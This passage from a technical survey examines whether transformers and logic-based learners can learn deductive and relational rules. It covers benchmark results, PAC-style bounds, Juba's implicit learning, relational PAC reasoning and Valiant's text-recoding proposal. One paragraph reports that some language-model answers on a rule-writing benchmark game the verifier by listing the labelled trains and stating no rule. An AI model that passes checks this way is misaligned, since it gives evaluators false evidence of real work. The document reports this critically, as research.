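### Training on the intermediate steps

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind BERT and current language models) from scratch on rules-first problems and tested them on answers-first ones. Earlier researchers had balanced the problems by the number of steps needed to reason backwards from the question. Vompa and Tammet found that this left another clue to the answer. When the answer was "no", forward reasoning usually ran out of new conclusions after very few steps, so a network could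 guess the answer from the number of forward steps. They therefore balanced the data by forward steps.

They also made three changes to the training:

- They added pairs of almost identical problems with opposite answers. A program removes or adds a rule or fact so that the answer changes, and then adjusts the rest to keep the totals nearly the same. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.
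- They let the network read the whole problem at once. A standard language model processes each word using only the words before it, which makes it sensitive to the order of the rules.
- They trained the network on two outputs for each problem, the bare answer and a list of all the conclusions on the way to it. The network could not look at the list when it gave the bare answer.

Vompa and Tammet trained networks with every combination of the changes to measure the effect of each. On answers-first problems within the training depth, the two-output training raised the accuracy of bare answers by an average of 19 percentage points. Reading the whole problem at once added 8 points. The pairs added 7 points when combined with the two-output training and nothing without it. They suggest that a network that can't yet chain has nothing left to learn from once the easy clues are gone.

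The large effect of listing intermediate conclusions fits the theory, since Cohen's recursive programs and ten Cate's nested formulas also become easier to learn when the examples include them. A network trained on these conclusions can learn one step at a time.

More layers also helped. With 8 layers, the networks did better when they wrote out the steps than when they answered at once. With 128 layers, the difference disappeared for problems of up to 6 steps, the maximum in training, but writing out the steps still worked better on deeper problems. Training can therefore get networks much closer to general chaining than BERT got, but the conditions here were favourable, with a vocabulary of 150 adjectives and a tag on each input word that marked it as, for example, a fact or the conclusion of a rule.

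*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives conditions under which a transformer trained by reinforcement learning generalises to problems with longer chains of steps. In its experiment, a network trained on problems that took at most four steps also solved problems that took up to eleven. The result requires the training data to include problems that take few steps.

Other networks do worse. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models performed about 10% worse on proofs of 16 to 19 steps, a length missing from their training data, than on proofs of 12 to 15 steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a network trained to apply a letter substitution twice. When it had to apply the substitution once and turn AABD into NNOQ, it wrote eight letters instead of four, as if there were still two steps,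 and then gave AABD as the answer. In all these cases the test problems have a length that never occurs in training, so R is infinite and the PAC guarantee gives no bound. Whether a network succeeds then depends on how it was trained and on which of the many functions that fit the training data well it happens to learn.

### Writing a rule that fits

The problems so far supply the rules, but in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) the model has to write the rule from labelled examples, which is the fitting problem of the earlier sections. The paper's benchmark, SLR-Bench, is based on a classic inductive logic programming puzzle about trains. Each train is labelled eastbound or westbound, and the facts give the colour, length, wall type and other properties of each of its cars. The model must write a clause such as "a train is eastbound if it has a car that is long", and a program runs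 the clause on the examples. Since a train can have several cars, the model has to work out which one matters, as in Haussler's problem.

The benchmark has 20 levels in four tiers, with more examples, more relations and longer rules at each level. On the 1,000 test problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning at length first, solved 93% of the "basic" tier, 29% of the "easy" tier and none of the "hard" tier. GPT-5, which does reason at length, solved 100%, 90%, 72% and 46% of the four tiers, and 77% overall, at a cost of $103. The earlier reasoning model o3 did about as well. In *PBEBench* (2025), the best model with public weights was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 52.5%.

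Helff and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on similar problems whose rules did not appear in the test. Its score rose from 7% to 54% on the easy tier and from 0% to 5% on the hard tier.

The program that checks the answers uses only the examples the model has already seen. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some answers that pass merely list the eastbound trains and state no rule. Like the learner that stores its data, such an answer fits the sample but is useless for a new train. Finding out whether a model has learned a rule therefore requires testing its answer on new cases.

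### Fitting the examples and holding on new ones

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether a model can infer a logical rule from labeled examples. A problem consists of four to ten scenes, each with up to 12 objects, two properties and two binary relations. The labels show which objects fall under an unknown concept, and the model must write one first-order formula about an object x that labels every object in every scene correctly. Batzoglou generates the scenes from a hidden formula and keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas. Each new scene must contradict at least one rival that fits all the earlier scenes. He also discards problems that a formula without "there is" or "for all" can solve.

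Of the 375 problems in which all facts are visible, Grok 4 solved 50.7%, GPT-5.4 43.5% and GPT-4o none. A common error was to replace a condition about everyone with a condition about someone. For example, if the hidden formula is "everyone x likes has insulted someone powerful", the model might write "x likes someone powerful".

For each problem, Batzoglou then generated five new scenes and labelled them with the hidden formula. GPT-5.4's successful formulas held in about 93% of the new scenes if they were at most one symbol longer than the hidden formula, but in only about 25% if they were longer. When several models had solved the same problem, the compact answers held in 87% of the new scenes and the bloated ones in 12.5%, so the difference is not merely due to harder problems having longer answers.

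The new scenes come from the same generator as the old ones, so this failure has a different cause from BERT's. The formulas are too long for the number of examples. There are about 15 symbols (properties, relations, connectives, quantifiers and variables), which allow at most roughly 15^s formulas of s symbols. A hard problem has about 100 labelled objects. If we treat these as independent examples, which is generous, the bound from the first section with δ = 0.05 limits the error of a fitting formula to

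ε = (s × 2.71 + 3.0)/100.

For 16 symbols the bound is 0.46, and from 36 symbols upwards it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound is pessimistic, since short formulas do much better in the tests. But it explains why length matters, because a long formula can handle each scene as a special case.

*Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, August 2026) tested newer models on 64 of the hardest problems, using a program that checks the model's formula on every labelled object and tries to repair it. The program looks for a condition to add with "and" if the formula accepts objects it should reject, and for one to add with "or" if it rejects objects it should accept. The next prompt includes the best formula so far and its remaining errors, and the process runs for up to six rounds. The program then shortens any formula that fits, without changing its answers on the given scenes. The table's figures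 are percentages of the 64 problems.

| System | First answer fits | Final formula fits | Final formula also right in every new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 57.8 | 89.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 37.5 | 81.2 | 32.8 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 40.6 | 75.0 | 26.6 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 17.2 | 51.6 | 18.8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 10.9 | 48.4 | 23.4 |
| Solver with chosen schemas | – | 28.1 | 25.0 |
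| Solver with general formulas | – | 15.6 | 4.7 |

The repairs are only part of the reason that models fit far more problems than they generalise on. When GPT-5.6 Sol answered the original prompt several times without help, 78.1% of its final formulas fitted and 29.7% were also right in every new scene. Its formulas are very long, averaging 197 symbols even after the program has shortened them. Across all the models, every formula no longer than the hidden one held in all the new scenes, but at most 1.7% of those more than 25 symbols longer did. Shortening a long formula rarely made it right. On the 64 hard problems, it reduced the average length from 128 to 98 symbols, but the share of all attempts whose formula held everywhere rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%.

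The last two rows show results from Z3, a constraint solver that uses no language model and had 30 minutes per problem. One version searches general formulas with a limited number of quantifiers. The other starts with a few schemas, such as "everything related to x is itself related to something with a certain property", and the solver fills in the relations and properties. On a larger set of 300 problems, the general search found a fitting formula for 41.3% and the schema search for 59.7%. About a third of the fitting formulas from the general search were right in every new scene, compared with 91% of those from the schema search.

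The theory predicts this result for a learner with a small class of candidates. Both searches had the same examples and the same exact check, but the schemas excluded most of the formulas that fit by accident. However, Batzoglou chose the schemas to suit this benchmark, and the solver found no fitting formula for 72% of the 64 hard problems.

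## 2012–2026: answering questions from examples without writing the rules down

A learner that writes down a rule must first find one, and that rule may fit only the examples. A system that only has to answer a question can avoid both problems by using its examples directly. Juba developed this approach in 2012 and called it *implicit learning*.

He illustrates it with a visit to an aviary. The visitor starts from the axioms that the birds there fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time most of the birds don't eat the fish, so she concludes that most of them can fly. She has seen no bird fly, and she couldn't work out from the axioms alone how many can.

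### One proof per example

The system receives a question, some axioms and a sample of examples in which some facts are hidden. For each example, it substitutes the visible facts into the axioms and the question, then looks for a short proof. It answers "yes" if the search fails in at most a fraction ε of the examples.

The system needs 1/(2γ²) · ln(1/δ) examples, where γ is a margin around ε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = δ = 0.05, that is 600. Suppose each example is a bird, and the question is whether it flies. A visitor sees 576 birds refuse fish and 14 eat it, and can't see what the other ten do. A bird that refuses fish isn't a penguin, so it flies. The system can't show that the other 24 birds fly, but the limit is 60 (ε × 600), so it answers "yes".

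If the axioms imply the answer for fewer than 85% of birds, the system outputs "no" with probability at least 95%. It outputs "yes" with probability at least 95% if some further knowledge would complete a short proof and the visible facts confirm that knowledge in at least 95% of examples. In the aviary, the further knowledge is "the bird does not eat fish". If neither condition holds, the system may output either.

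The argument for the guarantee starts with a hypothetical proof that uses the further knowledge along with the axioms. When an example's visible facts confirm that knowledge, substituting them into the proof turns each piece of the knowledge into "true". What remains is a proof from the axioms alone, which the system can find without having the further knowledge.

This works only if filling in facts never makes a short proof too long for the search. Juba shows that most standard proof systems have restricted versions with this property. One is *resolution*, which derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". If the search can use each derived clause only once and hold at most s clauses in memory, then for n attributes each example takes time proportional to the size of the axioms times n^(2(s−1)).

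Juba also needs a quick test of whether an example confirms a formula. He counts an "or" as confirmed only if one of its parts is visibly true, so "p or not p" fails when p is hidden, even though that formula is always true. Accepting every formula that is true for all possible hidden values would be more natural, but checking this is intractable in general.

### Why this is easier than finding a rule

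The number of examples needed does not depend on ln|H|, because the system tests one statement instead of choosing among many. The further knowledge can be a formula with thousands of conditions and can have exceptions. By contrast, nobody knows an efficient agnostic learner even for plain conjunctions.

A system can also answer many questions from one sample if the questions are fixed in advance. By the union bound, 3,363 examples are enough for a million questions. But the system searches for a proof in every example for every question, which adds up to about 3.4 billion searches.

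These results are consistent with the cryptographic hardness results, which concern predicting the label of a new case. Implicit learning only tests whether a given statement holds in nearly all cases. An eavesdropper could test the statement "if the ciphertext is this one, the message is 1," which holds in nearly all cases because almost no example contains that ciphertext. The statement with 0 in place of 1 holds for the same reason, so the tests don't reveal the message.

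Juba credits the general idea to Roni Khardon and Dan Roth, who showed in 1997 that a system with complete examples can efficiently answer certain questions about a world described by an unknown DNF formula, without having to learn the formula. Answering those questions by logic alone is NP-hard. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's abstract of Juba's talk *Efficient reasoning in PAC semantics*, incomplete examples offer a similar benefit, because a system that combines learning and reasoning can reach conclusions faster than known algorithms that reason from rules alone.

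### Infinitely many names

Juba's 2012 paper covers yes/no attributes, which can also describe scenes with a limited number of objects. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) allows axioms that begin with "for all" and range over infinitely many names. Names that appear in neither the axioms nor the question are interchangeable, so it is enough to fill in the names that do appear, plus as many others as there are variables in the axiom with the most variables.

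Suppose the axiom is "for all x and y, if x insulted y and Sue likes y, then Sue is angry with x", and the question is whether Sue is angry with Bob. The axiom has two variables, so the system considers Sue, Bob and two more people, trying different pairs from the scene until it finds a proof. Bob may have insulted Joe in one scene and Kim in another, and Sue may like both. A scene with 20 people has at most 153 pairs to try.

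The output is the share of scenes with a proof. With 738 scenes and 95% confidence, this share is at most five percentage points higher than the share of scenes in which the axioms really imply the answer. The guarantee in the other direction again covers unstated knowledge, which can now be a "for all" statement such as "Bob has insulted everyone". A scene needs to confirm this statement only for Sue, Bob and the two others, since nobody else can affect a question about Sue and Bob. The system therefore does not establish that Bob has insulted everyone, because, as Ge and Juba point out, it has checked the statement only on a finite part of the world.

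The positive results of the 1990s limited the length of clauses, the depth of their variables or the arity of their relations. Belle and Juba need none of these limits, because no step of their method searches for a clause. They restrict other things:

- An axiom can't contain "there is".
- The question must be about named objects. No finite scene can show that a statement about infinitely many objects is true.
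- For an efficient algorithm, the proof may split into cases only a fixed number of times z. The running time is then the size of the axioms times the size of the question, raised to the power z + 1.

*Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020) applies the same approach to statements about numbers when the data are imprecise.

### Averages in place of yes or no

*Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about probabilities and averages, whereas the aviary question has a yes/no answer for each bird. The axioms can state that something always holds, such as "heights are never negative", or bound an average, such as "the average height is over 60 inches". To prove a claim, the system adds the claim's negation to the axioms and looks for a contradiction.

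Suppose the axioms put the average of x at 0.6 or more, and the data put it at 0.5 or less. Then

10(x − 0.6) + 10(0.5 − x) = −1.

Both terms on the left have an average of at least zero, and the right-hand side is −1, so no probability distribution satisfies both bounds. In general, the system looks for an equation

σ₀ + Σ σᵢgᵢ + Σ rⱼbⱼ = −1.

Each gᵢ is never negative, each bⱼ has an average of at least zero, each rⱼ is a positive number, and each σ is a *sum of squares* of polynomials, so it is never negative either. If the polynomials have degree at most some fixed d, finding such an equation is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.

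Ge and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that tests drugs on mice. Under its axioms, a drug does not reach the second stage of the trial if, in some mouse, the tumour shrinks in at most 80% of the cases in which the mouse gets the drug. The laboratory wants to test the claim that every drug reaches the second stage. Mouse 1 always gets drug A, and its tumour shrinks 30% of the time, but faulty imaging hides 20% of the results at random. The data therefore show shrinkage in about 24% of cases, no shrinkage in 56%, and no result in 20%. If the tumour had shrunk in all the hidden cases, the success rate would be 44%. With 1,000 observations, sampling error adds about five points at 99% confidence, which brings the rate to 49%. This is still well below 80%, so drug A does not reach the second stage and the claim is false.

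The system never estimated the hidden results or built a model of the drug. The 44% is a worst-case bound, so it would still hold if the equipment hid mainly the successes.

Two simplifications keep the program small. Mice that the axioms don't mention are interchangeable, so one variable stands for the average of all of them. The program also uses a single matrix for all the examples. For a fixed degree and a fixed number of variables per axiom, its size is polynomial in the size of the axioms and the question.

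Belle and Juba's system could choose different names in every scene, but that would be wrong here. Ge and colleagues compare it to a lottery in which a player may pick a different ticket after each draw. The player would always win, and would estimate a ticket's chance of winning at 100%. Ge and colleagues' system therefore fixes the names once for all examples.

The further knowledge can again stay unstated. If it concerns what always holds, the examples must confirm it with probability at least 1 − 1/(2S), where S measures how large the terms of the equation can get. For S = 10 that is 95%, and for S = 50 it is 99%. The theorems as stated also require on the order of S²(n + d)^(n−1) examples, where n is the number of facts, which is impractical for all but tiny problems. The proof seems to need far fewer, because it only requires a good estimate of each of M averages, which takes on the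 order of S² ln(M/δ) examples. The paper has no experiments, and Ge and colleagues do not claim that the method scales in practice.

### The price, and how to avoid paying it

The only new statement an implicit learner produces is its answer, which can be added to the axioms and used in further reasoning. The knowledge behind the answer is spread over hundreds of small proofs, one per example. Juba concedes in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* that this may not be enough for a person who has to oversee the system. Nobody can find a mistaken rule and correct it. The owner also has to keep the examples, because answering the next question requires them.

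An implicit learner can answer a query even when no single fact explains the answer in every scene. Suppose the axioms are that Sue is angry with Bob if he insulted her friend or stole from her. No scene shows whether she is angry, but half show an insult and the other half a theft. Her anger can then be proved in every scene, so the implicit learner answers "yes". A system that looks for one fact that holds in all scenes and explains her anger finds none.

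That paper, from 2019, describes a way to obtain explicit rules without first learning everything the data support. The system works backwards from the question, checks each statement that would help the proof against the examples, and uses only those that pass. Juba suggests using this to detect fraud. Given past transactions known to be legitimate and a definition of "legitimate", the system would search for the properties that prove them legitimate, and a company could then check new transactions for those properties.

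The 2019 method fills in every name. For a rule with three variables and 1,000 names, such as the revenge rule, that gives a billion instances. In October 2026 Ge and Juba published a version that works with the variables themselves. To prove a clause, it

1. accepts the clause as learned if no example contradicts it;
2. otherwise accepts it if it merely adds alternatives to an axiom;
3. otherwise picks a condition p from the axioms, tries to prove both "the clause, or p" and "the clause, or not p" in the same way, and combines the two by resolution.

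A limit s on the number of clauses in memory keeps the search finite.

In one example, the axioms are that all squirrels live in trees and that all squirrels eat nuts, and the question is whether all squirrels are grey. Suppose one scene contains a brown squirrel that eats nuts and lives on the ground. The clause "x is not a squirrel, or x is grey" then fails step 1, and no axiom settles it. The system picks the condition "x lives in a tree". The clause "x is not a squirrel, or x is grey, or x lives in a tree" follows from the first axiom. The clause "x is not a squirrel, or x is grey, or x does not live in a tree" has no counterexample in the data, so the system learns it. Together, the two clauses prove that if the axioms hold, all squirrels are grey. The output includes the learned rule that squirrels in trees are grey, so anyone can read and dispute it. Eating nuts would not have worked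 as the condition, because the brown squirrel also eats nuts.

This search would not start without the brown squirrel. If the axioms and the missing rules hold in every scene, so does whatever follows from them. No example can then contradict the question, and the system accepts it at step 1 without any proof from the axioms. The guarantee then depends entirely on the assumption, discussed with Robust Logic, that a scene in which a rule fails reveals the failure with probability at least η. With η = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Ge and Juba's lower bound shows that checking one rule can take at least 58 scenes with any method.

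The 2019 paper mentions a stricter test that needs no such assumption, in which the system learns only statements that can be seen to hold in every example. In the aviary, the 14 birds that ate fish would be enough to block the proof. Ge and Juba's version also discards a rule after a single counterexample, whereas implicit learning tolerates a share ε of exceptions. Ge and Juba leave open how to allow exceptions without the error bound growing with the number of learned rules.

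The search needs more examples than a single check. Ignoring constants, it needs (N^(s−1) ln N + ln(1/δ))/(ηε), where N is the number of different conditions in the axioms. With N = 20 and the same η, ε and δ, that is about 3,100 examples for s = 2 and 60,000 for s = 3. The number of objects does not appear in the formula. Proofs of polynomial length may need s to grow with log N, which makes the number of examples grow slightly faster than any polynomial.

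### One large network

The methods so far assume many independent scenes, but a company with a social network or a database has only one. PAC semantics is little help here, because a rule with even one exception is false in that scene.

Kuželka, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains*, instead measure a rule's accuracy by the share of small groups of objects in which it holds. They show that a rule can be almost perfect by this measure and still lead to many false conclusions. For example, a million people might be linked in a chain, with only the first having a rare disease. The rule is "if x has the disease and x is linked to y, then y has it". Of the 500 billion pairs of people, only the pair at the start of the chain breaks this rule. But a system that is given the links and the first person's illness will infer that the second person is ill, then the third,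 and so on, until it has wrongly concluded that all 999,999 others are ill.

Kuželka and colleagues define two weaker kinds of inference. Under *k-entailment*, a conclusion counts only if it has a proof from the known facts about at most k objects, and those facts do not contradict the rules. Earlier conclusions do not count as known facts. With k = 2 the system makes one mistake in the chain, about the second person, and with k = 5 it makes four. If q is the share of groups of k objects in which the rules fail, C is the number of objects and a is the arity of the predicted relation, the number of wrong conclusions is at most

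q · C^k · k^a.

The bound for the chain with k = 2 is 4. For the absurd rule "if anyone has the disease, everyone does", q is still only two in a million, but the bound is four million, which is more than the number of people. k-entailment doesn't help here because each wrong conclusion needs only two people.

*Voting entailment* deals with that case by accepting a conclusion only if at least γ · C^(k−a) groups of k objects support it. With γ = 0.001 and k = 2, a diagnosis needs the support of 1,000 pairs. Under the absurd rule, only one pair supports the diagnosis of each healthy person, so the system makes no mistakes.

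The revenge rule involves three people and predicts a relation between two of them, so k = 3 and a = 2. Suppose it fails in one of every 10,000 groups of three people. The bound for k-entailment then exceeds the number of possible conclusions once the network has more than about 1,100 people. Under voting with γ = 0.01, the conclusions can be wrong for at most 9% of all pairs, however large the network is. But with 1,000 people, the system infers that Sue took revenge on Bob only if he insulted ten people she likes, and with 10,000 people only if he insulted a hundred, so it would miss most real cases of revenge.

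When a rule involves no additional person or object, as in "if x is a fan of the Coen brothers and y is a Coen film, then x likes y", k equals a, and the share of wrong conclusions under k-entailment doesn't grow with the network. Kuželka and colleagues note that the bounds agree with an earlier experiment, in which ordinary inference worked well when given facts about a few objects but fell behind other methods when given facts about many.

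If the system also has to learn the rules, it sees a random sample of people and all the facts among them. A thousand people form 166 million groups of three, but these count as only 333 independent examples in the guarantee, one for every three people. Suppose the system chooses among 10,000 rules like the revenge rule and finds one with no exceptions in the sample. The sample must contain about 66,000 people to guarantee with 95% confidence that k-entailment is wrong, on average, about at most a tenth of the pairs in a new group of 20 people.

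The sample must also be uniform, which suits dense networks better than sparse ones. If everyone in a network of a million people knows 100 others, each person in a random sample of 1,000 knows, on average, only 0.1 other people in the sample. A rule about friends of friends would hardly ever apply in the sample, so it would look accurate whether or not it is. Kuželka and colleagues leave guarantees for other ways of sampling a network to future work.

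## 2026: recoding text so that relational rules become k-DNF formulas

Implicit learning reasons directly from the examples without writing out rules. Valiant's May 2026 proposal for language models changes the examples. Before the model reads a text, a program adds marks that show who did what to whom. With these marks, a relational rule becomes a k-DNF formula, which his 1984 algorithm can learn. He calls the recoded text a *Unary Relational Integracode*. "Unary" means that each mark has arity 1, and "integracode" refers to how the code combines what a text states about an object in different places.

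### Two marks for each fact

For a text of N tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes), Robust Logic lists N^r entries for a relation of arity r. The new code instead splits the relation into r marks. Insulted(x, y) becomes Insulted¹ for the insulter and Insulted² for the victim, and the program puts each mark next to the word for that person. A word and its marks form a *block* of h tokens, so the text grows to hN tokens. With blocks of 5, a text of 1,000 tokens grows to 5,000, while Robust Logic lists a million entries for each arity-2 relation.

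Take the story of Bob, Joe and Sue, without the revenge. The program produces these blocks:

| Word | Marks in its block |
|---|---|
| Bob | Insulted¹ |
| Joe | Insulted², Likes² |
| Sue | Likes¹ |

The model should predict the mark Revenges¹ for Sue and Revenges² for Bob. Sue's mark follows if Bob's block contains Insulted¹, Joe's contains Insulted² and Likes², and Sue's contains Likes¹. Each of these four conditions is a yes/no attribute of one block, so their conjunction has no variables.

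In another text, the insulter and the victim may stand anywhere. The full formula for predicting Revenges¹ at block p is therefore an "or" over all pairs of other blocks i and j of the conjunction

Insulted¹ in i, Insulted² in j, Likes² in j, Likes¹ in p.

The "or" replaces "there is a y". All conjunctions have four conditions, so this is a 4-DNF formula.

The formula works only if the victim's two marks are in the same block. Joe's name appears in two sentences, so the program has to recognise that both refer to the same person. Valiant expects this step to be very useful, but the 2008 experiment with news sentences did not include it. The program also has to choose which facts to include, because a block of 5 has room for only four marks and the main character of a long story takes part in many more events. Valiant treats h as a constant chosen by judgment and hopes that 10 or less will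 do.

### Proposition 1

Valiant proves that such formulas exist for a family of rules that he calls *Core Robust Logic*. The condition of a core rule is an "or" of filled schemas, each with its own "there is" variables. The rule's *maximum arity sum* is the largest total arity of the relations in any one of these schemas, counting a relation each time it occurs. The revenge condition has a total of 2 + 2 = 4. If the rule gives "x stole from z" as a second reason, with a total of 2, the maximum is still 4. None of the six schemas in the section on Robust Logic has a total above 4.

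By Proposition 1, for every core rule of maximum arity sum k, there is a k-DNF formula over the marks that gives the same answer as the rule for its right-hand side whenever no relation occurs more than once in the scene. The rule itself may have exceptions, so this answer can still be wrong.

The proof relies on the restriction to single occurrences. If a scene contains only one insult, the block with Insulted¹ and the block with Insulted² must both belong to it, so the two marks together are equivalent to the original fact. A conjunction of marks is then true exactly when the facts it stands for are true.

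With this restriction, the proposition doesn't cover any scene with a grandparent, because a grandparent is a parent of a parent and such a scene contains at least two Parent facts. It also doesn't cover friends of friends or ancestors, for the same reason. Relations of arity 1 don't need the restriction, since a mark such as Proud is a complete fact and cannot be combined with the wrong partner.

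### When Joan likes Bill

If we add to the story that Joan likes Bill, Joan's block gains Likes¹ and Bill's gains Likes². The formula for Joan's block requires Insulted¹ in some block, Insulted² and Likes² together in another, and Likes¹ in Joan's. Bob's and Joe's blocks meet the first three conditions and Joan's meets the last, so the formula predicts that Joan takes revenge, although she has nothing to do with Joe.

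A longer formula over the marks cannot fix this. If Joan liked Joe and Sue liked Bill, every block would contain the same marks as before, but Joan would be the avenger. With three people who each like a different person, six sets of facts produce the same marks, and with five people 120 do. The recoded text still contains the original words, and a network can use their order to work out who likes whom. But an ordinary language model also receives the words in order, and the proposition does not cover the use of word order.

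Valiant gives the example of Joan himself. He replies that the network will learn some other function instead of this formula, and that this function will not make the mistake because tests will have shown that it holds on real recoded text. The formula only shows that the rules belong to a learnable class. He calls the method a "heuristic partial realization of Robust Logic".

This reply replaces the theorem with a test. But any predictor can be tested this way, whatever its encoding, so a test gives no reason to use the marks. If only one test case in 200 has a second pair like Joan and Bill, the network can get all of those cases wrong and still have an error below 1%.

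Valiant also mentions the "extreme measure" of making no relational predictions wherever a relation is repeated, which is easy to detect. This would prevent the false alarm about Joan, but it would also prevent any prediction about Sue. It would affect longer passages most, since common relations soon recur.

Numbering the facts would be less drastic. The program could write Likes-1¹ and Likes-1² for Sue and Joe, and Likes-2¹ and Likes-2² for Joan and Bill. Each numbered relation then occurs at most once, so Proposition 1 applies again. If each relation may occur up to five times, the revenge formula needs 25 versions of every conjunction, one for each choice of an insult and a liking, but k remains 4. The vocabulary of marks grows fivefold, and the program must number the facts without mistakes.

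### Composing rules raises k

Valiant shows that k can increase when one rule is substituted into another. Take the revenge rule and a second rule that y is in danger if someone powerful takes revenge on y. Substituting the first into the second gives the rule that y is in danger if y insulted someone whom a powerful person likes. Its conjunctions need Insulted¹, Insulted², Likes¹, Likes² and Powerful, so it is a 5-DNF formula, although the separate rules need only 4-DNF and 3-DNF.

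In general, the substitution subtracts the arity of the replaced relation from the total and adds the arity sum of its condition, here 3 − 2 + 4 = 5. Each further rule of the revenge type in a chain adds 2, so a chain of three such rules needs k = 8 and a chain of ten needs k = 22. The number of alternatives can also grow. If there are three reasons for revenge and a second rule mentions two different acts of revenge, the combined rule has 3 × 3 = 9 alternatives.

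The model can avoid the longer formulas by chaining between calls. A language model calls the network once for each token it outputs. Valiant's version would also output the marks, so one call could add Revenges¹ and Revenges² to the text and a later call could use them as conditions. Each rule then keeps its own small k. He argues that current models may work out some of these relationships inside the network during a call but lose them before the next one. With chaining, however, errors in the first prediction carry over to the second, and if the model predicts two acts of revenge, the marks no longer show who took revenge on whom.

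He considers it more speculative that a network could learn one rule in its first layers and another in later ones, and apply both in a single call.

### What "polynomial" costs

For fixed k, the number of possible conjunctions is polynomial in the length of the text, but it can still be enormous. The table assumes a window of 1,000 tokens with blocks of 5, which gives 5,000 places, and 100 relations of arity 2, which give 200 marks. To keep the count simple, any place can hold any mark. All figures are for one prediction at one word in the middle of the window. Valiant expects that linked words in real texts are often close together, so the last column assumes that they lie within 20 original tokens of each other. In that column, the first two rows count all places in the 41 blocks around the word being predicted.

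| For k = 4 | Whole window | Linked words within 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Possible conjunctions | 4.2 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Conjunctions true in any one text | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 71 million |
| Conjunctions in the revenge formula | 499 million | 570,000 |
| Mistakes Winnow can make, at most | 76 billion | 65 million |

The elimination algorithm needs examples in proportion to the first row, and even 10¹⁷ examples are far too many to collect. Winnow's mistakes depend mainly on the third row, and Valiant mentions such attribute-efficient learning as a reason for hope. He estimates the formula's length at about N^k in the worst case and M^k if linked words lie within M tokens, which here would be 10¹² and 160,000. These figures are rough because the four marks of the revenge rule fall on only three words, which reduces the count, but can occupy different places in their blocks, which increases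 it.

A learner designed to ignore the order of marks within a block would need only 1,140 conjunctions in the last column, one for each position of the insulter and the victim. Winnow would then make at most 109,441 mistakes.

The number of conjunctions grows quickly with the length of the rule. For the composed rule about danger, with k = 5, the 71 million conjunctions in the last column become 2.9 billion. Predicting revenge in one call and danger in the next takes about 73 million. Vardi's theorem of November 2026 suggests that k cannot be removed from the exponent for k-DNF formulas in general.

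Recoding also increases energy use. A standard transformer that represents each token by d numbers takes on the order of dN² + d²N steps for a text of N tokens. The first term comes from comparing every token with every other, the second from processing each token separately. Recoding multiplies N by h. It also multiplies d by some factor g′, since the vocabulary now includes the marks. If h and g′ are both 5, each term grows 125-fold.

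Valiant still hopes that recoding will save computation. If the marks make learning much easier, a sparser network may be enough, and its number of steps would ideally be proportional to g′hdN. For N = 100,000 and d = 4,000, the standard transformer takes about 4.2 × 10¹³ steps and the sparse one 10¹⁰, about 4,000 times fewer. But the sparse network for recoded text takes 25 times as many steps as existing sparse transformers for ordinary text. Recoding therefore saves computation only if a sparse network does as well on recoded text as a dense one does on plain text. The program that adds the marks also uses energy, though Valiant expects this to be a small fraction of the total.

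### Gradient descent and parities

Proofs show that the k-DNF formula exists for scenes without repeated relations, and that k-DNF formulas are PAC learnable for fixed k. The learnability proof concerns algorithms such as elimination, whereas language models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the network's weights slightly to reduce its error. The proofs don't establish whether gradient descent finds good predictors for recoded text, and Valiant says this needs experiments.

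For comparison, he uses *parities*, where the label is "yes" if an odd number of attributes in some unknown set of k are true. These functions are hard for *statistical query* learners, which see only approximate averages over many examples. When k is four, a guess that includes three of the relevant attributes does no better than a coin toss, so a learner can't tell from the averages that the guess is nearly right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, put the number of queries needed at about n^k for n attributes, although k·log n examples contain enough information. A parity is an exclusive "or" of its attributes, so the linear-equation method for such formulas avoids this limit when all labels are correct.

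Valiant counts deep learning among the statistical query methods and cites Barak and colleagues as evidence that it reaches the limit of those methods. They trained fifteen network designs on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 attributes out of n = 10, 20 or 30. In every setting, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for some learning rate. Transformers succeeded only with batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, and faster still for larger n. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly, although the network had been making steady progress that did not show up in the error.

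Every parity of k attributes is a k-DNF formula. For k = 4, it is an "or" of eight conjunctions, one for each way of making an odd number of the four attributes true. A training method that learned all 4-DNF formulas quickly would therefore also learn these parities quickly. With 5,000 places, n⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁴.

The formulas that come from relational rules may be easier. Write "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. The parity of a and b is then, up to its sign, the product ab, while the conjunction "a and b" is

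(a + b + ab − 1)/2.

Here a and b also appear separately, so each correlates with the label, and a learner can find one before the other. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general definition of a *staircase function*, which is a sum of products where every product of two or more attributes has at least one factor that can be removed to leave another product in the sum. A single conjunction of any length has this property. According to *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), the property is necessary and nearly sufficient for gradient descent to learn functions of few attributes with two-layer networks. An "or" of conjunctions may lack it, as the parities show.

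### How much depends on the data

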